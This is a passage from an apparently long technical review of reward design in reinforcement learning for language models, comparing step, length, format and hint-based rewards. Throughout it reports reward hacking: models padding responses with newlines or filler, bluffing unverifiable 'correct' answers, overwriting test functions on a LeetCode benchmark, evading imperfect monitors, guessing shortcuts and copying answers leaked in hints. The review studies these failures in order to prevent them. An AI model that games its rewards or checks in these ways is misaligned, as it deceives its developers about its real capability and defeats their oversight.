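Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to these responses. Each one contained an accepted answer, so the update reinforced its repetitions along with the mathematics. Treating repetitive responses as wrong hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition check, which searched for long identical passages, did not catch. The process reward model did not penalize the repetition either, since its training data contained no such responses.

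Premise 1 doesn't fully explain this failure. The step rewards were twice as large as usual, but the responses also earned the ordinary outcome reward, and a hint or an extra attempt could lead a model to the same weakness in the verifier. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the larger step rewards from that of the verifier's weakness.

### Paying for length

Longer responses often accompany better reasoning, so some developers have tried rewarding length directly. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, used the reward

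R = L/L_max + C

where L is the length of the response, L_max the most text the model can handle at once, and C is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

With the length term added, responses grew longer and accuracy fell, because the model more often hit its length limit before it reached an answer. This happened even though no wrong response could score above a correct one, since the length term is at most 1 and the gap between right and wrong is 2.

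This happens because the formula gives a short wrong answer about −1, while a response that fills the whole window and never answers gets about 1 − 1 = 0. Among wrong responses, rambling until the window is full therefore earns the most. On problems the model can't solve, all the responses are wrong, so length alone determines which ones the update favours, much as a format bonus does in a group of eight wrong answers.

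The premise behind the reward was also doubtful. Chen and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of competition problems and found that its correct responses averaged about 7,000 tokens and its wrong ones about 13,400. Hard problems take longer and go wrong more often, so this doesn't prove that length does harm. But a reward for length favours something that was associated with failure in this model. Chen and colleagues conclude that growing length is a consequence of better reasoning, not its cause.

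They also rewarded "reasoning actions", which they counted as uses of the words "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively":

R = min(A, 20)/20 + C

where A is the number of such words. This is an easy reward to cheat, since a model can write "wait" twenty times without reconsidering anything. But it was the only one of their methods that lengthened responses without a marked loss of performance. The cap of 20 probably helped. A model can reach it in a few paragraphs and then has nothing more to gain, whereas it reaches the maximum of L/L_max only by running out of room.

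Two other methods in the study are relevant to premise 3, the claim that guidance adds nothing new to exploit, although neither is a hint or a demonstration. Both left the outcome reward unchanged and altered only which rollouts the model learned from. One kept only problems on which correct responses were longer than wrong ones on average. The other compared the longest correct response with the shortest wrong one. Both methods made responses longer and hurt performance. A developer can therefore introduce a bias towards length without changing the reward function, by selecting rollouts in which the correct responses are longer.

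### Newlines in place of reasoning

In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained models of about three billion parameters to answer questions about charts. They wanted the models to explain their answers, and gave 1 point for a response of 150 to 400 tokens and 0 for any other length. A correct answer also earned 1 point.

When rewarded for length, some models padded their responses with newline characters or repeated a redundant step. This happened early in training, often with small models that did not usually write out their reasoning. Without intervention, such a model could collapse permanently because it was already earning the full length reward.

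Sinha and colleagues changed the reward to give half a point to responses of at least 100 tokens, so that the model could lengthen its responses gradually, and nothing to responses with more than five newlines in a row. The newline rule blocks only the exploit they had already seen. A model could still pad with spaces or empty phrases, just as the repetitive model in *Stop Summation* produced repetitions that its developers' measure missed. Sinha and colleagues don't report how much the padding reduced accuracy, or what happens without the length reward when everything else stays the same.

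*Chart-RVR* is also the best evidence for the other side. Sinha and colleagues added rewards for naming the type of chart and for reconstructing the table of data behind it, and then a further reward for reasoning that resembled a reference explanation. Averaged over six test sets, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B was:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, asked for the answer only | 62.9% |
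| None, asked for chart type, table and reasoning | 48.6% |
| Rewards for answer, format and length | 49.3% |
| The same, with rewards for chart type and table | 61.1% |
| The same, with a reward for similar reasoning | 65.2% |

The common combination of rewards for answer, format and length barely improved accuracy, while the additional rewards raised it by nearly 16 points. Most of that gain recovered accuracy the model had lost when it had to explain its answers. Compared with asking only for the answer, the improvement is about two points, though the trained model also gives its reasoning.

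### Format rewards that soon stop mattering

The survey by Zhang and colleagues covers developers' reports on their attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. In one of these projects, Open-Reasoner-Zero, the format reward reached its maximum within about 60 training steps. After that, nearly every response earned it, so it had little further effect on training, whether harmful or helpful.

The same project found that a model rewarded only for correct answers quickly picked up the format when given a well-designed prompt. Other developers evidently manage without a format reward too. Cheng and colleagues used none in PURE, and the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model they trained on the outcome reward alone scored 48.3%, against 48.0% for an established replication from the same starting model.

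According to a survey by Zhang and colleagues, two replications, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Logic-RL, also warned that format rewards can encourage reward hacking. Logic-RL trained models on logic puzzles and found that the format reward needed careful design to prevent cheating. As of May 2025, the survey found no rigorous experiments that removed only the format reward. The claims that format rewards are unnecessary and that they do harm are therefore plausible but weakly tested.

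Developers can also require a format without rewarding it separately. In their basic setup, Chen and colleagues gave 0 to any answer outside the designated box, even a correct one, and to any wrong answer inside it. The model therefore gets no reward for following the format unless it also solves the problem. The drawback is that a correct solution with a misplaced answer counts as a failure, which makes the stall slightly worse early in training.

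Sometimes format is the actual goal. Zhang and colleagues mention RL-Poet, a model with only 350 million parameters that learned to write verse from rewards for line length, capital letters, four-line stanzas and avoiding repetition. These rewards measure most of what writing in quatrains requires, though they are not a full measure of poetry.

### What the successful terms have in common

Developers usually recommend small weights, caps and dependence on correctness. The experiments support these unevenly:

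| Added term | Most it can add | Gap between right and wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed step scores (Gao and colleagues) | No fixed limit | 5 | Accuracy fell to less than half |
| Step scores with Delta (Gao and colleagues) | 1 | 5 | About the same as outcome reward |
| Length, L/L_max (Chen and colleagues) | 1 | 2 | Accuracy suffered |
| Reasoning words, up to 20 (Chen and colleagues) | 1 | 2 | No marked loss |
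| Chart type, table and reasoning (Sinha and colleagues) | 3.5 | 1 | Accuracy rose |

A small weight is clearly not essential, since the chart rewards together were worth more than three correct answers. It isn't sufficient either, because dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small bonus. Sinha and colleagues avoided that problem by never dividing by less than 1, so small differences stayed small. Cheng and colleagues mostly used a method without the division, but they got similar results when they tried PURE's mixed reward with GRPO's version, which includes the division, so dividing doesn't always cause failure.

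The evidence for capping added reward terms is stronger. Every successful term in the table has a cap, and the worst failure had none. But a model must be able to reach the cap and still finish the problem, as the two rewards from Chen and colleagues show. Even then, the model may reach it with filler, as happened with the newlines.

Penalties lower the cap to zero, so a model can avoid losing reward but can't earn any from them. Clip works this way, and so does DAPO's penalty for overlong responses, which short responses avoid without earning extra reward. Zhang and colleagues report that this penalty steadied DAPO's training and improved its results.

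The argument for making step rewards depend on correctness is strong, but there is less evidence for it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes several versions. Posterior-GRPO, a method for writing code, adds a step reward only if the program works. PAPO uses step scores only to compare correct responses with one another. PROF uses the scores to choose training examples rather than adding them to the reward, keeping correct solutions with high scores and wrong ones with low scores. The response "Happy Birthday." would gain nothing under any of the three. A correct solution padded with needless steps could still gain if the process reward model scores the padding highly.

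The improvement from the gated bonus in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* is still the clearest numerical support. Liu and colleagues remain cautious about step rewards in general, because they find that outcome rewards can do better in reinforcement learning and that noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

The chart rewards did not depend on a correct final answer, so they could teach the model something even when all its answers were wrong. Unlike the failed step rewards, they measured whether the chart type and the table matched known values. A program made the comparison, and a model can't reconstruct a table of data by writing filler. But Sinha and colleagues needed reference values for every training chart, which they got from a much larger model. Those values are the same kind of privileged information that a developer could have put into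 a hint.

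## More attempts, and a final check that can be cheated

Rollout scaling changes neither the reward nor the prompt, so it is the cleanest test of premise 3, that guidance adds nothing new to exploit.

Extra attempts can't add flaws to a verifier, but most verifiers already have some. A model that almost never finds a correct solution may almost never find those flaws either, and more sampling makes it more likely to find both.

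### What the extra attempts cost

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, a developer needs about ln(0.05)/ln(1−p) rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one success. That is 29 rollouts when p is 0.1, 299 when it is 0.01, and 2,995 when it is 0.001. Most problems in a training set need far fewer than 2,995, so sampling every problem that many times would waste nearly all the computation.

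Adaptive budgets reduce the waste. Knapsack RL, a method from 2025, divides a fixed total of rollouts among the problems according to how much the model is likely to learn from each and how much sampling each needs. Reinforce-Ada, from the same year, samples each problem until that problem has produced enough signal.

Suppose a training set has 900 easy problems with a success rate of 0.5 and 100 hard ones with a success rate of 0.01. If each problem gets eight rollouts, for a total of 8,000, about 8 of the hard problems yield a mixed group, meaning one with at least one success and one failure. If each easy problem gets four rollouts instead, the same total allows 44 for each hard problem, and about 36 of the hard problems yield a mixed group. The number of easy problems that do so falls from about 893 to 788.

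### The honest share of rewarded attempts

Let p now be the chance that a rollout earns the reward honestly, and q the chance that it earns the reward by exploiting the verifier. On average, N rollouts contain Np honest successes and Nq exploits, so the honest share of the rewarded rollouts is

p / (p + q)

The share of rewarded rollouts that are honest doesn't depend on the number of attempts. If the probability of an honest success is p = 0.001 and the probability of an exploit is q = 0.01, that share is 0.001/0.011, or 9%. A group of eight rollouts will usually contain no rewarded ones, and a thousand will contain about one honest success and ten exploits. An adaptive budget that stops at the first reward doesn't help, because that reward goes to an exploit ten times out of eleven.

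If a hint raises p to 0.2 and leaves q at 0.01, the honest share becomes 0.2/0.21, or 95%. Guidance can therefore reduce reward hacking, which is a stronger claim than premise 3.

For this to work, the hint must raise p by a larger factor than q. A hint that reveals how the tests work might raise q to 0.5, and the honest share would then be only 29%. A hint that gives away the answer makes the calculation invalid, because copied answers would count as honest successes. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), a model trained with such help earned more and more reward but failed when the help was missing or misleading.

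Training can also widen whatever gap exists at the start. Take a simplified model that chooses among three kinds of rollout (honest success, exploit and failure) and has one adjustable score for each. All rewarded rollouts in a group get the same advantage, so GRPO on average raises the scores for honest successes and exploits in the ratio p to q. The more common kind pulls ahead, which makes it more common still:

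| Starting rates | Honest share at the start | Honest share when 99% of rollouts earn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.001, q = 0.01 | 9% | 0.1% |
| p = 0.2, q = 0.01 | 95% | 99.7% |

Larger groups make this process faster or less noisy, but they don't change its direction.

All this assumes a check that only passes or fails each attempt. If the verifier gives graded scores and the developer keeps the highest-scoring attempt, more attempts do change the ratio, because the attempt kept is more likely to be one the verifier scored too high by mistake. Suppose 1% of attempts mistakenly get a higher score than any honest one. The developer would then keep a wrongly scored attempt 5% of the time with five attempts and 53% of the time with 75.

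*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports this effect in robot control, where the system picked the action with the highest predicted reward. When it chose among 75 candidates instead of 30, safe completion on one group of tasks fell from 82% to 70%, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. Some of these tasks were selected because they showed the effect, and the system was choosing actions during use, not training.

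### An exploit that always pays

The simplified model optimistically assumes that training can make successful honest solutions more common without also making failed ones more common. In practice, both may begin the same way, so reinforcing one also reinforces the other.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a case where the model commits to an approach at the start. They asked models whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. Tests can't prove that a function is correct, so the answer "correct" was rewarded without a check, and a model could always get the reward on a buggy function by bluffing that it was correct.

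Let s be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, r the reward for a confirmed bug, and b the reward for the bluff. To a first approximation, training favours honesty when

s · r > b

Before training, the two code models in the study gave a valid input in 73.5% and 70.8% of their honest attempts. If a confirmed bug and a bluff earned the same reward, bluffing would have the higher expected reward because it never fails. For the first model, the reward for a confirmed bug would have to be at least 1/0.735 = 1.36 times the reward for a bluff to make up for the failed attempts.

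The 95% in the hint example now looks less safe. Suppose the model tries the exploit in 1% of its rollouts and always succeeds, while its honest attempts succeed about 20% of the time. Most of the rewarded rollouts are honest, but an honest attempt earns only 0.20 on average, while an exploit earns 1. If advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, each exploit gets +0.79, while the honest attempts average about −0.01. If training reinforces the approach as a whole, the exploit becomes more common even though it starts out rare.

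Honest attempts can still win out over bluffing if they become reliable quickly enough. Bottman and Oblomkov showed this on logic puzzles by comparing two reward schemes that gave the same average reward at the start. One rewarded an honest attempt only if a program confirmed it. The other gave rewards at random, so a model gained nothing by getting better. With s · r at 0.95 times b, all four runs with the real check dipped towards bluffing and then recovered, ending 68% to 85% honest. All four runs with random rewards collapsed.

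They also tried improving the model first. On harder puzzles, a preliminary round of training raised s from 0.66 to 0.77. The improved model then stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. At the same payoff, the original model's honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, and was at most 47% after 160 training steps. The preliminary round was ordinary training with a stricter reward and no hints, but the result supports the idea that raising honest success before the exploit takes over can change a run's outcome.

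A developer could instead increase the reward for honest attempts, but when s · r was three times b, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Raising s through guidance avoids this particular problem because it leaves the payoffs unchanged.

### A loophole left open on purpose

A public benchmark shows how quickly training can make a very rare exploit routine. Models solve medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, and the benchmark deliberately lets a solution interfere with the function that tests it. The prompt names the function but doesn't mention this weakness. A correct solution earns 3 points, and using the required code format earns 0.5.

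Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B hacked the test or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. In every training run, it found the weakness within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, it hacked in 79% of attempts, and in another 14% it gave a correct solution but interfered with the test anyway. Models trained without the weakness hacked about 0% of the time.

A rate of 0.09% offers little protection, because each training step used 256 rollouts. The chance that at least one of them contains a hacking attempt is 1 − 0.9991^256, or 21%. Over 4,096 rollouts, which is 16 steps, it is 97.5%. Not every early attempt succeeds, so the first rewarded one may come later. With four times as many rollouts per problem, training would reach 4,096 rollouts in four steps. Rollout scaling therefore lets the model find the existing exploit in fewer steps, though it adds no new exploit here.

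The benchmark's developers tried several remedies, running each three times. Two of the remedies used a monitor that flagged suspected hacks. One was a penalty that cancelled the reward for a flagged rollout, and the other was screening, which removed the rollout from the update.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Models trained with either remedy coded at least as well as models given ordinary training without the weakness. Screening did worse than the penalty when the monitor made mistakes. Across all monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. A language model judge that was right only about half the time still gave some protection when used for penalties, but two of the three screening runs with that judge ended in hacking. The less accurate monitors also reduced how much the models learned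 about programming.

The penalty protected better than screening did, which counts against the general claim that leaving the reward alone is safer. A penalty is an added reward term, while screening leaves the reward function unchanged and only changes which rollouts the model learns from. But the penalty has a different purpose from a bonus for format or length, and it can't help a model that has never solved the problem.

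Penalties can also be too small. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks. A caught hack keeps its 0.5 points for format, and a missed one gets 3.5, so the average is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest wrong answer in the right format gets 0.5, less than the 0.8 an average hack earns. The developers saw one run in which this difference let hacking spread. A penalty above 3.33 points would make an average hack earn less than an honest failure. But an honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns 0.5 + 3p on average, which is more than 0.8 once p exceeds 0.1. A hint that raises p above 0.1 could therefore make an imperfect penalty sufficient, at least while the hint is present.

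The developers also tried inoculation prompting, in which they told the model during training that exploiting the flaw was acceptable, then left out this instruction afterwards. They hoped the model would connect hacking with the instruction and stop hacking once it was gone. This gave modest protection, but the results varied a lot between runs, and some models hacked almost as much as before.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) gives another case where an added reward reduced hacking. It trained a model on programming tasks with a test that could be gamed, and added a reward for responses that a second model judged to be human work. Hacking rose briefly around step 30, then fell back to near zero, probably because the second model learned to recognise hacking as machine work once it became common.

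### When honest success is out of reach

The ratio p/(p + q) suggests that models will hack more when honest success is rare. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) tested this with the same planted weakness and two other small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

Both models went through the same three phases in each of their five runs. In the first ten steps they often interfered with the test, but they wrote new tests that their own solutions failed. They then returned to honest attempts until about step 25. Few of these succeeded, and the models went back to hacking with a version that worked. Because q counts only exploits that earn the reward, it excludes the failed exploits of the first phase. A model may try an exploit often before practice makes it effective.

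Wu and Tang then made honest reward scarcer by limiting how many correct rollouts could contribute to the update at each training step, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. Because the problems and the weakness stayed the same, this is the most direct evidence that scarce honest reward can lead a model to use an exploit.

They also tried easier problems, which is closer to giving a hint. Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had a lower rate of correct solutions, still returned to hacking. A developer therefore can't assume that making honest success modestly more common will prevent hacking.

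The models that learned to hack were also worse at solving problems. Without access to the test, Phi solved 1.2% of the LeetCode test problems after learning to hack, compared with 15.2% when it was trained with the weakness closed. The figures for Llama were 1.9% and 6.8%.

Evidence from already trained models points mostly in the same direction. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, each with a hidden solution file and a software bug available. Most models hacked more as the games got harder. The experiment included only ten games for each combination of model, game and level. It also involved no training, so it shows what models do when games get harder but not how they learned to do it.

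Other results look like exceptions. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that hacking rates were lower on LeetCode, where they reached at most 14%, than on HumanEval, an easier set of programming problems. The paper's explanation is that harder problems also make the hack harder to carry out. In this report's terms, q falls along with p.

In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents built machine-learning systems for tasks with planted shortcuts. Judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as hacks overall, but only 16.3% in a task where the data contained nothing to learn, so honest success was impossible. The low figure seems to contradict the scarcity account, but it may reflect the judges' instructions more than restraint by the agents. Agents in this task often read the hidden labels and used them to choose among their systems, and the judges had instructions not to count this by itself as hacking.

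Difficulty affects both rates. Hacking should increase when the honest solution gets harder but the exploit stays easy, as in the experiment with the cap. If the exploit also gets harder, the share of honest solutions could rise or fall.

### Right answers by wrong methods

So far, "exploit" has meant a result the verifier should have rejected. A verifier that checks only the final answer has another weakness, because it must accept any correct answer, however the model reached it.

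Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, checked solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems for what they call solution hacking. This is when a model replaces an essential step with guessing, searching or recall. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated the primes' size from that number's sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until one product matched. The answer was correct, but the model had skipped the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

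Such shortcuts were far more common on hard problems:

| Problems | Solutions with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Textbook problems | 2.2% |
| Competition problems | 28.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | 37.4% |

Among answers marked correct on the two harder sets, the share with a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1. A panel of language models identified the shortcuts and agreed with human experts about 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions, so the true rates are probably higher. Whether a search counts as cheating also depends on the purpose, since someone who only needs the six primes has no reason to object to it.

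The rate of shortcuts did not depend on difficulty alone. Models took shortcuts in only 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a hard set of physics problems, compared with 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that the rate was lower on PHYBench because formulas are harder to guess and check than whole numbers. If so, a developer could lower q by choosing problems whose answers are hard to guess, without adding a reward term or a hint.

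Ren and colleagues told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and to admit when they could not solve a problem rigorously. The strictest instruction cut the shortcut rate from 22.3% to 6.9%. Reported accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but much of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts, since the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%.

An outcome reward might teach this behaviour, since guessing sometimes earns a reward and giving up never does. Ren and colleagues did no training, so they offer this only as a conjecture. Their comparison of successive models gives it mixed support. The rate of shortcuts fell across recent GPT and Gemini versions, but rose from 20.4% to 35.2% between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

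The experts also found that about 3% of the sampled problems were defective, with a wrong reference answer or conditions that nothing could satisfy. If the reference answer is wrong, sound reasoning can't earn the reward, so every rewarded attempt reached the answer some other way. This matters for adaptive budgets, which spend more attempts on problems that models rarely solve. If 3% of a training set were defective in this way and all of those problems were among the hardest tenth, they would make up 30% of that tenth, which gets the most sampling.

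### Memorised answers and invented reasoning

*To Reason or to Fabricate* (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026) provides evidence from training that models can use wrong methods. It studies models that have already seen the answers to their training problems, which can happen when developers reuse problems at several stages. Such a model may recall the answer and invent reasoning that leads up to it, which still earns the full outcome reward.

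Lin and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They chose about 5,000 problems each in mathematics and medicine that the model could not solve reliably. They trained it on the final answers, with explanations for only a fifth of the problems, and then used reinforcement learning on the same problems. On medical questions, test accuracy rose after reinforcement learning, but a stronger language model rated the reasoning behind correct answers as worse than before.

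They also measured a gap that is positive when the model produces the reasoning more easily before the answer than after it. On the reused mathematics problems, the gap fell from 14.84 in the original model to 6.08 after training on answers and 0.93 after reinforcement learning. Memorised answers probably explain why it nearly disappeared on those problems, but some of the decline must have another cause, because the gap also fell on problems outside the training set, from 13.72 to 6.92 and then 4.28.

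Their remedy, HIPPO, uses hints to produce examples of what to avoid. For each correct rollout, the model writes several more responses with the answer in its prompt. A judge compares the original rollout's reasoning with the reasoning in each hinted response, and the original earns an extra reward if it wins more than half of the comparisons. Comparing solutions is easier for the judge than scoring one alone. When small judges scored single solutions, two of the three were right only slightly more than half the time.

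| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average accuracy, trained on mathematics | Average accuracy, trained on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, with some explanations | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| The same, then outcome reward | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| The same, with a judge scoring single solutions | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| HIPPO | 55.5% | 55.4% |

HIPPO improves on the outcome reward by only 1.5 and 2.4 points, and it needs extra rollouts and a judge. Scoring single solutions lowered accuracy, much as summed step scores had in earlier experiments. But the outcome reward alone had encouraged invented reasoning, and a carefully built extra reward reduced it. HIPPO used hints to produce bad examples rather than to guide the model, which is their usual purpose. With the answer in the prompt, the model produced the poor reasoning that HIPPO trained it to avoid.

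## Hints in the prompt, and whether the gains survive their removal

Most developers use a hint to lead the model to a correct solution, which the update then reinforces. HIPPO is an exception. Premise 4 is that the model will still write correct solutions after the hint is removed.

Most hint methods keep the hint in the prompt both when the model samples its attempts and when the update changes their probability. SAGE did worse when Liao and colleagues left the hint out of the update.

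### What the update improves

For a problem q with a hint h, the update works on

Σ A_i · log π(τ_i | q + h)

so it raises the chance of success given the problem and the hint:

p_h = P(correct | q + h)

A user who types in the problem alone depends on the unhinted success rate instead:

p = P(correct | q)

The formula has no term for q alone, so training could raise p_h from 0.3 to 0.9 and leave p at 0.001 if the model learned only to follow whatever advice comes after the problem. When p does rise, it is because the same weights produce the responses with and without the hint.

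Qu and colleagues expect some carry-over because guided and unguided attempts pass through some of the same situations. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a problem has one key step. Unaided, the model finds the step in 1% of its attempts and finishes correctly from there 10% of the time, so p is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. A hint then supplies the step, and the model practises the rest until it finishes correctly 60% of the time. If that skill carries over completely, p rises to 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006.

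That is six times better, but a group of eight unhinted attempts will still be mixed only about 5% of the time. The model has not practiced finding the key step, because the hint always supplied it. A vaguer hint would leave some of that work to the model, but the model would succeed less often.

### SAGE gives a hint only after a group fails

SAGE needs a reference solution for every training problem, and Liao and colleagues used solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The model being trained turns each solution into hints at three levels of detail.

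One of their examples is to find the sum of all bases b > 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The level 1 hint is to rewrite both numbers as expressions in b, which gives b + 7 and 9b + 7. Level 2 adds that b + 7 must divide any combination of the two in which b cancels. Level 3 gives the combination, 9b + 7 − 9(b + 7), and the next step, which is to list divisors. The model then only has to work out that the combination equals −56, find that b can be 21 or 49, and add these to get 70.

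Each time a problem comes up in training, SAGE goes through these steps:

1. The model makes eight attempts without a hint (four for the slower Qwen3-4B).
2. If at least one is correct, GRPO uses this group as usual.
3. If all are wrong, the model writes a level 1 hint and makes a new group of attempts with the hint in the prompt.
4. If these all fail too, it repeats this with level 2 and then level 3.
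5. GRPO updates the model on the last group, with that group's hint still in the prompt.

All attempts in a group share one hint, so none earns a higher reward because it had a better hint. The hint writer is told not to reveal the final answer.

A cheaper version, SAGE-Light, skips the repeated sampling. If the model solved a problem in less than 35% of its attempts during one pass through the data, the problem gets a hint one level stronger in the next pass. The average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks, all without hints, were:

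| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Training time (Qwen2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 37.8% | 65.8% | – |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% | 68.7% | 25.3 hours |
| SAGE-Light | 23.0% | 41.9% | 68.9% | 1.2 times as long |
| SAGE | 23.9% | 42.3% | 70.0% | 2.3 times as long |

SAGE beat GRPO by 2.0, 1.2 and 1.3 points, and it usually beat the baselines that imitated another model's solutions by much more. It also beat GRPO by 0.7 to 1.2 points on two tests outside math, although all the training problems were math problems.

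These gains are small and come mostly from benchmarks with few problems. For Qwen3-4B, SAGE's largest lead was 7.1 points on AIME25, which has only 30 competition problems. On the other five benchmarks together, it led by less than 0.2 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, two thirds of the gain came from AMC23, another small set.

Liao and colleagues also tested ten checkpoints of each run on the benchmarks and reported the one with the best average. They did the same for GRPO, so this doesn't obviously favour SAGE. But picking the best of ten noisy scores inflates the reported result for every run, especially those whose scores fluctuate most.

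SAGE's longer training time further complicates the comparison. A GRPO run with 2.3 times the computation might have closed part of the gap. With nearly equal computation, SAGE-Light led GRPO by 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points.

### Which problems the model can now solve alone

Benchmark averages are an indirect test of premise 4. A more direct one is to see whether the model now solves the problems that once needed hints. Liao and colleagues counted the training problems for which a run never produced a correct attempt:

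| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 56.9% | 29.8% | 21.8% |
| GRPO | 40.2% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| SAGE | 30.0% | 8.2% | 1.0% |

They don't say whether they count successes with a hint. If they do, the last row is lower partly because hints make problems easier, and the table shows nothing about solving problems without hints.

SAGE gives a hint only when a whole group of unhinted attempts at a problem fails, and the number of problems that needed one fell as Llama trained. But the run went through its 15,000 problems about 4.3 times, so the model was returning to problems it had already practised. Ordinary GRPO also makes more problems solvable over time, and without knowing how often whole groups failed under GRPO, we can't tell how much of the decline came from hints.

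*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for its own method, NuRL. (This is not the Chen who, with other colleagues, rewarded models for length.) NuRL first trains with plain GRPO until progress stops, then adds a hint whenever all attempts at a problem fail. For Qwen3-4B, the share of training problems with at least one correct attempt before any hint rose from 66% to 70% during the hint stage, but stayed at around 66% in a GRPO run without hints.

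This is good evidence for premise 4, because the hint is absent from the attempts counted. The gain is modest, since fewer than 2,000 problems remained at that stage and four percentage points of those is fewer than 80 problems.

On six benchmarks, NuRL beat GRPO by 1.62 points with Llama-3.2-3B, 1.75 with OctoThinker-3B and 0.79 with Qwen3-4B when the models wrote their own hints. Hints from the stronger GPT-o4-mini raised the gains to 3.44, 3.04 and 1.37 points. Extra sampling can't explain the gains, because GRPO used 16 attempts on every problem, while NuRL used eight and added eight more only if all of the first eight failed.

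Chen and colleagues also claim that hints raise the upper limit of what a model can solve. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Llama answered about 64% of questions correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts after GRPO, and 70% after NuRL. But GPQA gives four options per question, so random guessing would reach nearly 100% in 1,024 attempts. A score of 64% means that the model kept choosing the same wrong options on the remaining questions. Hints made its answers more varied, but it may not have known more science.

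### When the hint contains the answer

Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of hint, from the least revealing to the most:

- an abstract cue that names the knowledge needed
- the first quarter of the steps in a solution
- a full explanation of why the answer is correct
- the answer itself, with an instruction not to accept it blindly

The more a hint revealed, the worse the model did afterwards. The researchers found that training with the answer in the prompt "frequently induces reward hacking". The model learned to output the answer it had received, which earned the full reward in training and was useless at test time.

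This is a counterexample to premise 3, that guidance adds nothing new to exploit. The reward function and the verifier were unchanged. A verifier that only compares answers can't detect copying, but this matters only if the model has something to copy, which the hint provided. Premise 3 therefore doesn't follow from premise 2, because what a model can exploit depends on its prompt as well as its reward.

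The counterexample concerns a crude kind of hint that few developers would choose. Partial solutions and explanations are more common, and both can give away the answer. Chen and colleagues found that explanations often did so in passing. They report no hacking rate for any of the four kinds, and the main results for SAGE and the other hint methods are also accuracies. Accuracy without hints is an indirect test for copying, since a model that learned only to copy would do badly, but it doesn't show how many of the rewards in training came from copying.

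A hint can also do harm when the model doesn't need it. Chen and colleagues tested four ways of timing the hints with Llama-3.2-3B:

| Hints start | Which problems get them | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (GRPO) | None | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| At once | All | 53.4% | 24.8% |
| At once | Only those with no correct attempt | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| After GRPO has converged | All | 53.1% | 26.6% |
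| After GRPO has converged | Only those with no correct attempt | 58.0% | 28.3% |

Three of the four did worse than no hints. Giving every problem a hint lowered the MATH-500 score by more than three points, regardless of when the hints began. Chen and colleagues suggest that unneeded hints keep the model from learning to solve problems independently. Hints on easy problems also make more groups entirely correct, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

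### Hinted and unhinted scores after training

If a model comes to depend on hints, the gap between its scores with and without them should widen. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) published enough figures in *KnowRL* to check this. They trained OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a small model already specialised in mathematics, with short "knowledge points" as hints. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, solved each problem, extracted the principles the solution required and checked them for leaks. People revised any that failed.

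| Problems | | Without hints | With hints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight benchmarks | Before training | 60.5% | 63.6% | 3.2 points |
| | After training | 70.1% | 74.2% | 4.1 points |
| Training problems | Before training | 22.4% | 33.5% | 11.1 points |
| | After training | 64.3% | 77.0% | 12.7 points |

(One passage gives 73.47% for the trained model with hints on the benchmarks, which would make that difference 3.4 points.)

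The model's score on the benchmarks rose by 9.6 points without hints and by 10.5 points with them. The differences between hinted and unhinted scores grew slightly, but more than nine tenths of the improvement remained when the hints were removed. If the model had learned only to use hints, its unhinted score would not have risen.

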